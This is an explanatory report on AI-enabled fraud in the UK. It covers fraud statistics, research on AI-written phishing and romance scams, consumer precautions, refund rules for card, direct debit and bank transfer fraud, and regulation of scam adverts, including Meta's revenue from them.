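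A general increase in reporting explains little of the rise. Direct fraud reports grew by 15% in the year to June 2026, and at that rate the 193 AI-related reports would have risen to 222. The other 734 must come from some mixture of more AI scams, more victims recognising them and better recording.

### What banks and the Crime Survey count

Authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick the victim into making a bank transfer, cost £576.4 million in 2025. The figure comes from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which uses data from the trade body's member banks and payment firms. Losses grew 19% in a year but cases only 7%, to 248,070, so the average loss rose from about £2,090 to £2,320.

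UK Finance sorts these cases into eight types of scam, none defined by AI, but the trends offer some indirect evidence. Investment scam losses reached a record £221.5 million, purchase scam losses £118.1 million and romance scam losses £39.2 million. Criminals could use fake videos, fake shops and chatbots in all three. But the record has other possible causes. UK Finance points out that victims can take years to realise that an investment or romance was false. Some of the losses recorded in 2025 will therefore come from scams that began before today's AI tools were available.

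By contrast, losses to impersonation scams fell, although cloned voices should be especially useful in them. Criminals posing as bank staff or the police took £55.5 million, and other impersonators took £36.9 million, both the lowest totals since 2020. UK Finance credits fraud prevention and customer education. Criminals may have used more cloned voices in 2025, but any losses this added were smaller than the reductions from other causes.

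The Crime Survey for England and Wales also covers unreported fraud, because interviewers ask people about crimes they have experienced. Its latest estimate is 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026, up 11% from 4.1 million. Bank and credit account fraud, which usually means criminals obtaining or using someone's bank or card details, made up 2.8 million of these incidents and accounted for the increase.

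The survey's fraud estimates haven't closely tracked the spread of AI. They were 3.4 million fraud incidents in the year to March 2017 and 3.2 million in the year to March 2024, by which time chatbots were widely available. The estimate then jumped to 4.2 million the following year, according to an earlier ONS release. Criminals may have needed time to adopt the new tools, but other changes that year could also explain the jump.

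| Series | Latest figure | Whose losses | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report Fraud, AI-related | 956 reports, £9.6 million (year to March 2026) | People and organisations in England, Wales and Northern Ireland | A report in which the victim identified AI |
| UK Finance, authorised fraud | 248,070 cases, £576.4 million (2025) | Customers of member firms across the UK | A defrauded account with a confirmed loss |
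| Crime Survey | 4.5 million incidents (year to June 2026) | People aged 16 and over in private households in England and Wales | An incident described to an interviewer, with or without a loss |

Adding these figures together would count some frauds several times. For example, a woman who sees a fake Martin Lewis video and sends money from two accounts could appear as two cases in the bank data, one police report and, if an interviewer visited her, one incident in the survey.

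The 956 reports are a tiny fraction of the 4.5 million incidents, but they leave out everyone who didn't notice AI or didn't go to the police, so that fraction doesn't measure AI's share of fraud. Dividing the 348,944 reports by the 4.5 million incidents doesn't give a reporting rate either, because Report Fraud takes reports from businesses and from Northern Ireland, and the survey covers neither.

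Even losses from the same type of fraud in the same year don't match. For investment fraud in 2025, Report Fraud recorded £879.8 million and UK Finance £221.5 million. Victims can tell the police about money lost by any route, including cryptocurrency, while UK Finance counts only transfers that its members have confirmed as fraud. Of the 4.2 million survey incidents in the year to March 2025, about 1.2 million involved no loss and another 2.1 million ended in a full refund. The NTS estimate of 6.4 million victims of fake adverts doesn't match any of these series either.

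### Do AI-written scams work better?

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested whether people respond more often when AI does the writing. Participants talked to human and AI partners who followed the same instructions for winning their trust. The conversations lasted a week, according to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026). Participants complied with requests from the AI 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human partners. They also trusted the AI more, though some briefly doubted that it was a person because it seemed to know so much.

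*Synthetic Trust Attacks* treats this as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators. The experiment is good evidence that AI can keep up a convincing relationship for a week. But the human partners were presumably not professional fraudsters, and agreeing to a request in an experiment is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with phishing emails, which try to get the reader to click a harmful link. An AI system gathered public information about each target and wrote a personal message, and 54% of recipients clicked. Human experts did about as well, but only 12% of recipients clicked in traditional phishing emails, the kind most people receive.

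Personal details in a message may matter more than the software that writes it. The same paper cites a 2018 experiment, years before ChatGPT, in which an automated tool wrote messages about topics from people's social media pages. Between 30% and 66% of recipients clicked.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails based on public social media posts less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personal ones tended to arouse less suspicion. Seven of the 10 most suspicious had little personal detail, compared with two of the 10 least suspicious. The study can't show whether human-written emails with the same personal details would have aroused as little suspicion.

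Ratings are also weaker evidence than behaviour. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied the amount of workplace detail in AI-written messages and asked people what they would do, but it stresses that choosing "open link" in a survey is not the same as clicking. It also notes that making messages easier to produce doesn't make every message convincing.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Some of them clicked, and several later explained why in interviews. This confirms that AI-written messages can fool older people, but the study did not compare them with human-written ones.

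A 54% click rate does not mean that 54% of people would lose money. In most frauds, the victim still has to enter a password, read out a passcode or make a payment after clicking, and a bank may step in before the money leaves.

### How cheaper scams can raise losses

AI could increase fraud by making each attempt cheaper, even if no attempt became more convincing. Suppose a gang spends £10,000 a month contacting people at £2 each, and one person in 1,000 loses £2,000. The gang reaches 5,000 people, takes £10,000 from five of them and breaks even. If AI cut the cost to 20p each, the same budget would reach 50,000 people and the gang would take £100,000 from 50 of them.

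| Invented example | Cost per person | People reached | Victims | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | £2.00 | 5,000 | 5 | £10,000 |
| AI cuts the whole cost by 90% | £0.20 | 50,000 | 50 | £100,000 |
| Same, but the scam works half as often | £0.20 | 50,000 | 25 | £50,000 |
| AI removes only a 20p writing cost | £1.80 | 5,556 | 5 or 6 | About £11,100 |

In the third row, AI makes the scam worse at fooling people, but total losses are still five times as high as without it. Lower costs also make people with little money profitable targets. If the gang spends £2 on each person it targets, it needs £2,000 from each victim to cover its costs, but at 20p it needs only £200.

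Cheap text does not necessarily make fraud cheap, as the last row shows. If writing accounts for just 20p of the £2, and the rest goes on adverts, phone staff and moving the money, free writing raises losses by only about 11%. The Quantum AI scheme is probably closer to this row than to the second. Gangs also cannot expand forever, because spam filters adapt and people stop believing a message they receive repeatedly.

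### Transformation or cheaper versions of old crimes

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, takes the more dramatic view and expects fraud to escalate significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming easier to obtain, according to Zawya's *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442bln in 2025*. INTERPOL also says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, and that "agentic" AI systems can plan and run a whole campaign by themselves. If software can replace the people who phone victims for weeks, it removes one of the largest remaining costs, and the second row of the table becomes more realistic. The romance experiment suggests software can replace them, at least in written conversations.

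The profit figure needs more caution because gangs that were already large and well organised may have adopted AI first. Gangs using AI would then earn more than others even if AI contributed nothing.

The National Crime Agency (NCA) leads the UK's work against organised crime. Its *National Assessment Centre Fraud assessment 2025* (2026) considers it "almost certain" that criminals will use generative AI more, and "highly likely" that language models are already increasing the volume and sophistication of phishing. But it finds that criminals currently use these tools to improve existing frauds rather than to invent new ones. They also buy stolen data, ready-made phishing kits and software that disguises where a call comes from, none of which has to involve AI.

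Most payment fraud still relies on stolen card details. Criminals used them to buy something remotely in about 3.2 million of the 4.06 million cases that UK Finance recorded in 2025, with an average loss of £132. AI can help write the message that tricks someone into revealing a passcode, but the criminal also needs the card details.

The most famous deepfake frauds are not typical. The NCA describes a case from February 2024 in which a finance worker transferred £20 million after a video meeting with fake versions of colleagues. That was more than three times the £5.6 million UK Finance recorded for all fraud involving impersonated chief executives in 2025.

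Criminals may also be using cheaper methods to maintain their profits. The NCA thinks they probably need to target more people to do so, because prevention and public awareness have improved. Card fraud fits that explanation, since there were 44% more cases in 2025 than in 2018 but losses were 11% lower. Authorised fraud does not, since its losses grew faster than its cases. AI might have helped criminals hold longer conversations and extract larger sums, but a few big investment frauds coming to light would have the same effect.

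The NCA's account fits the period these records cover better than INTERPOL's, which is largely a forecast. The records are also slow to show change, because the bank figures stop in December 2025 and the newest Crime Survey includes crimes from as early as July 2024. Neither would yet show a sharp increase in AI fraud in the second half of 2026.

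## Whether the recommended precautions work

When NTS launched the AI Scam Watchlist, it promised to set out how consumers can protect themselves, but it did not list the steps in the announcement. The fullest version of the advice is a 2026 factsheet on deepfakes by Friends Against Scams and the Deep Truth Project. Its main advice is to check any unexpected request through a different channel, however genuine the voice, face or message seems.

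### The recommended steps

Anyone who gets a distressed call from a relative asking for money should hang up and ring back on a number they already have. Using a different phone is safer, because criminals can sometimes keep the line open after the victim thinks the call has ended. Families can also agree a code word. Age UK advises never texting it or sharing it online, where a fraudster could find it.

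Criminals can make a bank's real number appear on the screen, so people should also hang up on calls that seem to come from their bank. They should wait a few minutes, then dial 159, which connects callers to most UK banks. The number for the police is 101. No real bank or police officer will ask anyone to move money to a "safe account".

The factsheet also recommends a household rule of waiting at least an hour before answering any urgent request for money. The delay can disrupt a scam, which usually depends on speed, and a real emergency can wait that long.

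People who see a celebrity promoting an investment can look the firm up on the FCA's register and its list of unauthorised firms instead of clicking on the advert. To guard against being impersonated, people can check their credit report for free, ask the fraud prevention service Cifas to put a warning flag on their name, and ask their bank to switch off voice recognition.

National Trading Standards published separate advice on online shopping with its June 2026 warning about chatbots. It told shoppers to be wary of very low prices, run the site through a website checker, read independent reviews and check the web address for misspellings or extra characters. It also told them to look for company details, clear delivery and returns policies, and a secure way to pay. In November 2025 it had already advised paying by card or through a platform such as PayPal, and being suspicious of any seller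 who wants a bank transfer.

### Looking for glitches or judging the request

Consumer organisations disagree about whether people should also try to spot the fake itself. Which?'s *How to spot and avoid AI scams* lists clues such as lip movements slightly out of time, blurring, unnatural blinking and robotic voices. For phone calls, it repeats advice from Vidby, an AI translation company, to laugh or ask the caller to sing. In SME Today, an analyst at BrokerChooser, a broker comparison firm, suggested asking rapid questions and getting a video caller to turn the camera.

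Friends Against Scams advises people to "judge the request" rather than rely on spotting glitches, because the technology improves every few months and good fakes fool even experts. The warning signs are urgency, secrecy, pressure not to check, and a request for money, personal details, codes or images.

Looking for signs of a fake is a reasonable precaution because it takes little effort, catches crude fakes, and suits adverts, where there is nobody to ring back. In a video test that Which? ran in March 2026, 30% of participants judged all three of their clips correctly, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The published results imply that participants got about 64% of the clips right on average, so many people notice something.

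A fake can have no visible flaw, so someone who checks it against a list of warning signs and finds none may be falsely reassured. The lists also go out of date, as Age UK found with the advice to ask a video caller to wave a hand. BrokerChooser's analyst expected an "um" or "uh" to show that a speaker was real, but AI voices with those hesitations fooled most listeners in the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues.

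Which? also sent eight fake videos to deepfake researchers at Kingston University, whose tools conclusively identified only three as fake. A second expert analysed three of the eight and judged them all fake, but the Kingston team had classed the same three as real.

The evidence supports the factsheet. Listeners in the voice experiments often did little better than guessing, and the share of fake videos that viewers caught depended heavily on the software used to make them. Glitches such as distorted hands are still a reason to stop. In the ASA's view, images in adverts that look AI-generated don't prove a scam, but they justify extra checks. People should also check when they see nothing wrong.

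Judging the request works only when the request is unusual. Banks don't normally ask customers to move their savings, but a fake shop that asks £40 for a dress is making an ordinary request. Genuine retailers also run sales with deadlines. Perhaps for this reason, the NTS advice on websites still relies partly on appearances, such as bad spelling and awkward layouts.

### Which step stops which scam

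The table compares the main steps with the scams they might prevent, assuming that people remember to take them.

| Step | Fake shop, including one recommended by a chatbot | Fake call from a relative | Direct debit set up with a cloned voice | Fake investment video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring back on a known number | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Agree a family code word | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dial 159 | Only to report it | Only to report it | Only to report it | Yes, if done before paying |
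| Wait an hour | Sometimes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Check the website or firm independently | Often | No | No | Usually |
| Check bank statements | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards, and may be the first sign | Afterwards |

Ringing back is the strongest defence against a fake family emergency because it works however good the voice clone is. A code word is useful when the real relative doesn't answer, but both people have to remember it under stress. Friends Against Scams cites no trial of code words, and the best evidence for them is indirect. For example, one older person in a focus group had escaped a scam by asking the caller a question about the family. A code word should be safer than such a question, because a criminal may find the answer on social media.

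Waiting an hour would interrupt many scams. *AI deepfakes are now convincing enough to trick people easily* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from the security company Kaspersky showing that more than half of UK victims paid within 30 minutes, though some of them would presumably still have paid after an hour. A short delay is much less useful against investment fraud, in which victims may send money over several months. "David", the retired engineer in Surrey, had plenty of time to think while his false balance grew.

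An independent check suits investment fraud better. The FCA warned about Quantum AI in May 2025, so anyone who looked up the name after that could have found the warning. Investment Week reports that in November 2026 the FCA again urged consumers to check that firms are legitimate. A new scheme may not be on the warning list yet, but it won't be on the register of authorised firms either. Fraudsters can also use the name of a real firm, so investors should contact the firm using the details on the register.

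Checking a shop's web address can be hard. Of the five copycat addresses that NTS published in June, only the one imitating Dunelm misspelled the name. The four Russell & Bromley copies spelled both names correctly and added hyphens or words such as "London" and "officials". A shopper could normally compare a suspicious address with the retailer's official one, but Russell & Bromley no longer had an official site.

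None of the main steps prevents the direct debit scheme. The business that hears the cloned voice doesn't know the family's code word, and switching off voice recognition protects only telephone banking. Only refusing to answer "lifestyle surveys" might stop the scheme, because it denies the criminals the recording and the personal details. Once they have those, people can only limit the damage. Louise Baxter, head of the NTS Scams Team, urged people to check their bank statements regularly, LBC reported.

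### What website checkers can tell a shopper

Ask Silver's checker works through its website or WhatsApp. The user sends a picture or screenshot of a suspicious advert or message, and AI software replies with warning signs to look for. The software draws on data from the FCA, Google and Ask Silver's own database. The internet safety organisation Get Safe Online offers a tool called Check-a-Website, which it launched with Cifas, according to Friends Against Scams.

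NTS recommends both services as a way to scan for "known threats", but a new shop may not be known yet. Ask Silver discovered the copycat sites because its users sent them in, so the first people to check a new site may get less protection than those who check it later.

NTS calls these tools "approved" without explaining who approved them, and gives no error rates for either. Shoppers would need to know how many fake shops the checker misses and how many genuine ones it wrongly flags. Suppose 10 in every 100 unfamiliar shops are fake, and a checker detects half of them without flagging any genuine shop. Ninety-five shops would pass, five of them fake. Passing the check would cut the risk from 10% to about 5%, which is worthwhile but doesn't make it safe to pay by bank transfer.

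### What training and warnings achieve

*ShieldUp!* (2025) describes a trial of a game that teaches people to recognise online scams. The researchers compared its players with people who received general awareness material and with a control group. Everyone judged five scams and five genuine offers before the training, immediately afterwards and 21 days later.

Players became better at recognising the scams than either of the other groups, and the improvement was still present at the 21-day follow-up. Both the game and the general material initially made people more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback and shopping discounts, but this had faded by the follow-up. The results are encouraging, although judging examples in a test is easier than noticing a scam during a busy day. The trial also doesn't show whether the improvement lasts longer than 21 days.

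Teaching people to think about a request may work better than giving them a list of clues. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 trial in which Jensen, Dinger and colleagues taught some people rules for recognising phishing emails and gave others "mindfulness" training in pausing to think about a message before acting. The mindfulness group was less susceptible to phishing than the group that learned more rules or a group with no training. Adding pictures to the lessons made no significant difference. Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing the factsheet's approach directly, but it used emails, not voices or videos.

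Warnings may do less to protect people from scams they can't see. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* summarises another experiment, in which telling people they were susceptible made them more likely to avoid phishing but had no effect on their precautions against password cracking. The direct debit scheme is more like password cracking, because the victim sees nothing until the money has gone. A general warning about cloned voices may therefore not persuade many people to check their statements.

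Some organisations train people at the moment they make a mistake. Jansson and von Solms (2013) sent simulated phishing emails, showed a warning screen to anyone who clicked a link or opened an attachment, and then emailed them optional training. They inferred learning from weekly changes in the number of unsafe reactions. Such changes are hard to interpret because a less tempting email can also reduce clicks.

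Friends Against Scams tells readers that people who have heard of voice cloning are very hard to fool with it. That claim goes further than the evidence above, and Friends Against Scams cites no trial for it. Des Healey, the kitchen fitter from Brighton, had heard Martin Lewis's own warning and still believed the fake video. Practice at detecting fakes also barely helped the listeners in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

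### A card payment to a fake shop

Heather Harris paid £120 for two blouses from one of the shops Which? investigated. Suppose she had used a credit card. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card provider jointly responsible with the seller if the seller breaks the contract or misdescribes the goods, so a buyer can claim from the card provider even after the shop has disappeared.

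Section 75 applies only to items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. The limit applies to each item, so two blouses at £60 each would not qualify. Most of the purchases in the fake shop cases were also too cheap, including the £40 dress and the £50 jacket.

Buyers of cheaper items can ask for a chargeback, which also works for debit cards. The card provider tries to recover the payment from the seller's bank if the goods never arrived or didn't match their description. Chargeback comes from the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, so it isn't a legal right, and the seller can contest it.

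Buyers usually have 120 days to claim from their card provider. Harris's returned parcel took five months to come back from China, so a shopper who waited that long before claiming could miss the deadline. If the goods are of poor quality, the buyer may also have to show that they returned them or tried to, so proof of postage is worth keeping even if the parcel never clears customs.

Paying by bank transfer gives shoppers much weaker protection. The reimbursement rules for transfers let the bank deduct up to £100, so a shopper claiming for a £50 jacket could get nothing back. The rules also exclude disputes about the quality of goods, and a bank might treat a claim as one of these if the shop sent something.

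### A direct debit the customer never agreed to

Suppose a woman discovers that an unfamiliar company has collected £25 a month from her account for eight months. Under the Direct Debit Guarantee, she can ask her bank for an immediate refund of the full £200 because she never authorised the payments. The Guarantee has no excess, upper limit or deadline, and she doesn't have to argue with the company first. She should also cancel the direct debit to stop further payments.

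The business may later use the cloned recording to challenge the refund, which the bank could then reverse, as Co-op Bank did in the earlier dispute. The customer could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but it is unclear how easily she would win, because NTS has not reported how any dispute over a cloned voice ended.

The Guarantee does not cover repeated card payments, which some of the fake health adverts use. The factsheet advises victims of those scams to ask their card provider to cancel the payments and try to recover the money.

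### A bank transfer to a false investment

Payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud since 7 October 2024 (Yurday, 2026, *APP scam reimbursement*). Before that, refunds were mostly voluntary and depended on the bank. The rules cover Faster Payments, which carries most everyday UK transfers, and CHAPS, which people use for large or urgent ones. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money split the cost equally.

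The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) sets the refund limits for Faster Payments. It first planned to require refunds of up to £415,000 (PSR, 2023) but cut the maximum to £85,000 per claim (PSR, 2024). Firms can deduct an excess of up to £100, unless the customer is vulnerable.

If "David" had sent his £20,200 to fraudsters' accounts in the UK under these rules, he could have recovered at least £20,100. The man who told Which? he had lost more than £162,000 could have claimed no more than £85,000, leaving him at least £77,000 short unless his bank chose to pay extra. More than 99% of reimbursable claims fall within the £85,000 limit, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned.

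The average reported loss to AI investment fraud is also well below the limit, at less than £19,000. Friends Against Scams reported in October that Report Fraud had received more than 1,300 reports of AI-enabled investment fraud between January and August 2026, with losses totalling £24.3 million. People aged 60 or over made nearly 80% of the reports.

A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent in ignoring its warnings, failing to report the fraud promptly, not answering its questions, or not agreeing to involve the police. It can't use this exception against a vulnerable customer. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, according to the PSR (2026). That doesn't prove customers were careful, because firms told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use.

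The exclusions are a bigger problem for victims of fake investment videos. The rules do not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers between two accounts the victim controls. Many of these schemes involve cryptocurrency, as the ASA's alerts showed. If David had moved his money to a cryptocurrency account in his own name and then sent it to the fraudsters, he would normally have had no claim under the rules. Frontier Economics estimates that fraud losses through payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025.

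Victims must also notify their bank within 13 months, which may be too short for investment fraud. Refundee, a company that represents fraud victims, found that its clients took up to 18 months on average to report investment fraud. Its clients may be slower to report than most victims, and Refundee has an interest in a longer deadline. But long delays are plausible, because victims have no reason to complain while their balance appears to be growing.

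Published refund rates differ because they cover different claims. The PSR says victims got back 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the first 18 months, but this covers only claims that firms accepted as reimbursable. Frontier Economics counted nearly all confirmed losses, including many outside the rules, and found that firms repaid 65%, up from 54% before the rules began. For someone who doesn't yet know whether their case qualifies, 65% is the better guide. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because the firms recorded cases differently.

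Firms close 82% of all claims within five business days, but many victims never make a claim. In a January 2025 survey cited by Frontier Economics, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rules, and just half of victims asked for their money back. Telling people about the rules could therefore recover money that training them to spot deepfakes would not have saved. The PSR planned to consult on changes to the rules in December 2026, so the limits and exclusions may change.

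Victims should first call their own bank, which charges nothing for a claim. Friends Against Scams warns that criminals often ring people again after a fraud, posing as the police or as a company that can recover the money for a fee.

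## What platforms, banks and government must do

### Whether warnings put the burden on consumers

Which? gives shoppers tips on avoiding fraud but objects to making them responsible for stopping it. In 2025, Sue Davies of Which? told the BBC, when discussing fake jewellery and clothes shops, that "the onus should not fall on consumers". The watchlist came a year later, but her objection applies to any warning that tells people to protect themselves.

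Anabel Hoult, the chief executive of Which?, and Martin Lewis wrote to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, on 19 May 2026 (full text in White (2026), *Martin Lewis*). They said that platforms let anyone pay to put an advert in front of millions of people without checks, and that platforms have the technology to prevent fraud but lack the incentive. If they are right, the watchlist relies on users to spot adverts that platforms could have refused to publish.

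The case for warnings is that they are quick and cheap, while enforcement is slow, especially once suspects are abroad. National Trading Standards' *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) gives two examples. A man involved in a fake recruitment scheme fled to Thailand, and a court sentenced him only in February 2026, eight years after NTS first reported the case. The main defendant in a modelling fraud with over 6,000 victims has eight and a half years to serve, but the authorities have not found him yet. NTS at least knew who these men were, whereas the ASA did not know who ran Henry's Boots.

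Local campaigns can also achieve a lot. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) describes a Metropolitan Police campaign against courier fraud, in which criminals typically send someone to collect cash or cards from the victim. In the three London boroughs it targeted, offences involving a loss fell by 50% and the money lost fell by 67%. The campaign went well beyond warnings, as officers visited people, installed call blockers and worked with banks and jewellers. The Home Office gives no figures for similar boroughs without the campaign, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

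For these reasons a watchlist is worth publishing, but it isn't enough on its own. Several kinds of company could stop a scam before the consumer has to notice it, and their legal duties differ greatly.

| Who | What they could do | What the law requires now | What is voluntary or still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and search companies | Refuse or remove the advert | Action on fraudulent posts and search results, but not yet on paid adverts | Advertising duties, expected in 2027 |
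| Website registrars and hosts | Take the fake shop offline | Nothing specific under the Online Safety Act | Removal when investigators ask |
| Telephone companies | Block the call or withdraw the number | Ofcom's rules against misuse of numbers | An industry charter and possible identity checks |
| Banks | Stop or refund the payment | Refunds for most victims of bank transfer fraud | Guidance on good practice |
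| AI companies | Refuse the request or close the account | Little, except for AI search | Their own rules against fraud |

### The law on scam adverts

The Online Safety Act 2023 treats fraudulent posts and fraudulent adverts differently. If a criminal uploads a fake Martin Lewis video as an ordinary post, the platform already has duties to keep it from users and remove it quickly. A minister explains these duties, which have applied since March 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026). The Act's duty covering fraudulent paid adverts is not yet in force.

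Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) defines a fraudulent advert as one that the service is paid to display and that amounts to one of the fraud or financial services offences listed in the Act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. An advert for a shop that sends nothing should qualify, but a seller of poor goods, like C'est La Vie, could argue that its advert was misleading rather than fraudulent.

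Ofcom (2026) published a draft code with nearly 40 measures in July. Platforms would have to check that people opening an advertising account really work for the business they name, and that anyone advertising investments is legally allowed to. They would also have to ban fraudulent advertisers and stop them from returning. Trusted bodies such as the police would get a dedicated channel for reporting adverts. No major platform has all of these measures.

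The check on investment adverts would be particularly useful against schemes like Quantum AI. Scammers can use cloaking, which shows a platform's scanners a harmless page while sending users to the scam. Checking who the advertiser is doesn't depend on which page the scanners see. The check would be weaker against criminals who hijack a genuine advertiser's account, so Ofcom also wants better account security.

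Platforms that offer AI tools for making adverts would have to test whether criminals can misuse them. In 2025 Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters journalist, bought Facebook and Instagram adverts that promised an absurd return of 10% a week. Meta's systems ran the adverts and offered to improve them with AI, as Horwitz recounts in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. More than 20,000 people saw them, and dozens enquired.

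Ofcom's timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Act became law in October 2023, and a year later Ofcom announced a significant delay to the advertising code. In December 2025, Lord Clement-Jones complained in the House of Lords that the consultation had moved again, to mid-2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 11th December 2025*, 2025). It ran from 10 July to 2 October. Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027, and the code then needs Parliament's approval. The government expects the duties to take effect in 2027, and Lewis expects this to happen at the end of that year.

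Ministers backed Ofcom's proposals on 1 December 2026 but did not bring the duties forward. The Treasury minister Lucy Rigby said people would expect a scam advert on television or in a newspaper to come down immediately, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*.

Once the rules apply, Ofcom will be able to fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment or advertising companies withdraw their services. *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines* (Lipson, 2026) reports that Meta has gone to court to reduce the fines it could face.

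### Adverts the new duties will miss

The duties cover only the largest services. A social media platform qualifies if it recommends content to users and has 34 million users in the UK, or seven million if they can also share content. A search service qualifies with more than seven million. Much of the advertising on other websites and apps is sold in automated auctions, through several intermediaries between the advertiser and the page. The Home Office accepts that this system largely falls outside the Act.

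The fake M&S advert that appeared during a game of solitaire would therefore probably fall outside the new rules, and so would many of the mobile game adverts that prompted ASA alerts in 2025. Lipson mentions another likely example, a deepfake of Richard Branson promoting a quack diabetes cure on news websites.

For these adverts, the government is relying on a partnership with the Internet Advertising Bureau UK, the industry's trade body, which will report to ministers in early 2027. The government has promised to legislate before the next election if cooperation doesn't work.

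A Which? survey of 1,501 UK adults who had been defrauded in the past two years gives a rough idea of how much each route matters (Cavaglieri, *Scammers are thriving on Meta's social media platforms*). Of the online scams they described, 55% spread through social media and 12% through adverts or pop-ups on other websites and apps. The social media figure includes messages and fake profiles as well as adverts. WhatsApp played a part for 17% of people tricked into authorising a payment. Better checks on advertisers would do little to stop scams that strangers send by message.

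The European Union is further ahead. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam adverts, including AI-made endorsements by public figures. The investigation began in April 2024, and a confirmed breach could cost Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest it. The British maximum is higher, but Ofcom cannot yet impose it for paid adverts.

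### What platforms earn from scam adverts

The best evidence on platforms' income from scam adverts comes from internal Meta documents, which Reuters obtained and reported in November 2025. Late in 2024, Meta staff projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. This total includes adverts for illegal gambling and banned medical products. Another document put revenue from adverts showing clear signs of fraud at $7 billion a year.

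According to the same documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, and charged suspects below that threshold more for their adverts. In early 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he would not give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta charged suspicious advertisers more to make them less competitive, and in tests both scam reports and advertising revenue fell. Meta also said that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen 58% in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025.

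Some of Meta's objections are reasonable. A threshold for bans protects honest businesses from mistakes, and a projection made for planning may be too high. But Meta has the data to publish a better estimate and has chosen not to.

A later Reuters report in the Pulitzer Prizes' collection is more relevant to fake shops, many of which have links to China. In 2024 Meta calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A specialist team cut this share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure. This supports Hoult and Lewis's argument about incentives, because Meta had shown that it could halve the share within months.

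The figures for Britain are much weaker. Juniper Research estimated that platforms earned £430 million from scam adverts shown to UK users in 2025, according to The Independent's *95 billion scam adverts shown to Britons on social media last year* (2026). The bank Revolut, which has to refund many fraud victims, commissioned the study. Juniper used public data and did not have the platforms' accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Social Media Platforms Earn Billions from Scam Ads* (2026). The Europe-wide estimate of £3.8 billion matches the figure Hoult and Lewis used in their letter.

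Juniper's estimate that platforms earned £430 million from UK scam adverts in 2025 is hard to believe given its own estimate of losses. UKTN's *Social media platforms gained £430m in 2025 from UK scam ads* (2026) reports that users lost £44 million to these adverts. Criminals would have spent almost £10 on advertising for every £1 they took, a loss they could not have sustained for long. Ofcom's estimate that victims lose over £200 million a year is higher, but still less than half the advertising bill. Either losses are far larger than both estimates, or platforms earn much less than £430 million from scam adverts.

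### Hosts, telephone companies and banks

A fake shop also needs a web address and somewhere to store its pages. The Online Safety Act applies to services where people post or search, so it generally doesn't cover the companies that register addresses or host ordinary websites. The Fraud Strategy's measures on online infrastructure don't give them a duty either. Investigators usually have to find a site and ask for its removal. The Home Office planned to trial an AI tool in 2026 that would check suspicious sites for signs of fraud and request their removal, which could speed up removals.

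Telephone companies already have to follow Ofcom's rules. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened investigations into Vonage Business and Voxbone over concerns that scammers were misusing numbers the companies held. Leading firms also signed a voluntary agreement, the second Telecommunications Fraud Charter, in November 2025, promising to share intelligence and trace suspicious calls to their source. The Home Office will report to Parliament on their progress every six months until the end of 2027.

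It is still relatively easy to get a UK phone number with little proof of identity. The Home Office planned to seek evidence in 2026 on stronger identity checks and a licensing scheme, and to develop a central record of who holds each number. These measures could make it harder to run the "lifestyle surveys" that supply recordings for voice cloning, since a working number is one of the few things the callers need.

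Banks carry the heaviest legal responsibility because they must refund most victims of bank transfer fraud. The platform that showed the scam advert contributes nothing to the refund. Cavaglieri argues that consumers and banks are paying for fraud while technology companies profit. The refund rules give banks a strong reason to question suspicious payments, but don't give platforms a similar reason to refuse suspicious advertisers. Large fines could give platforms that reason if Ofcom imposes them.

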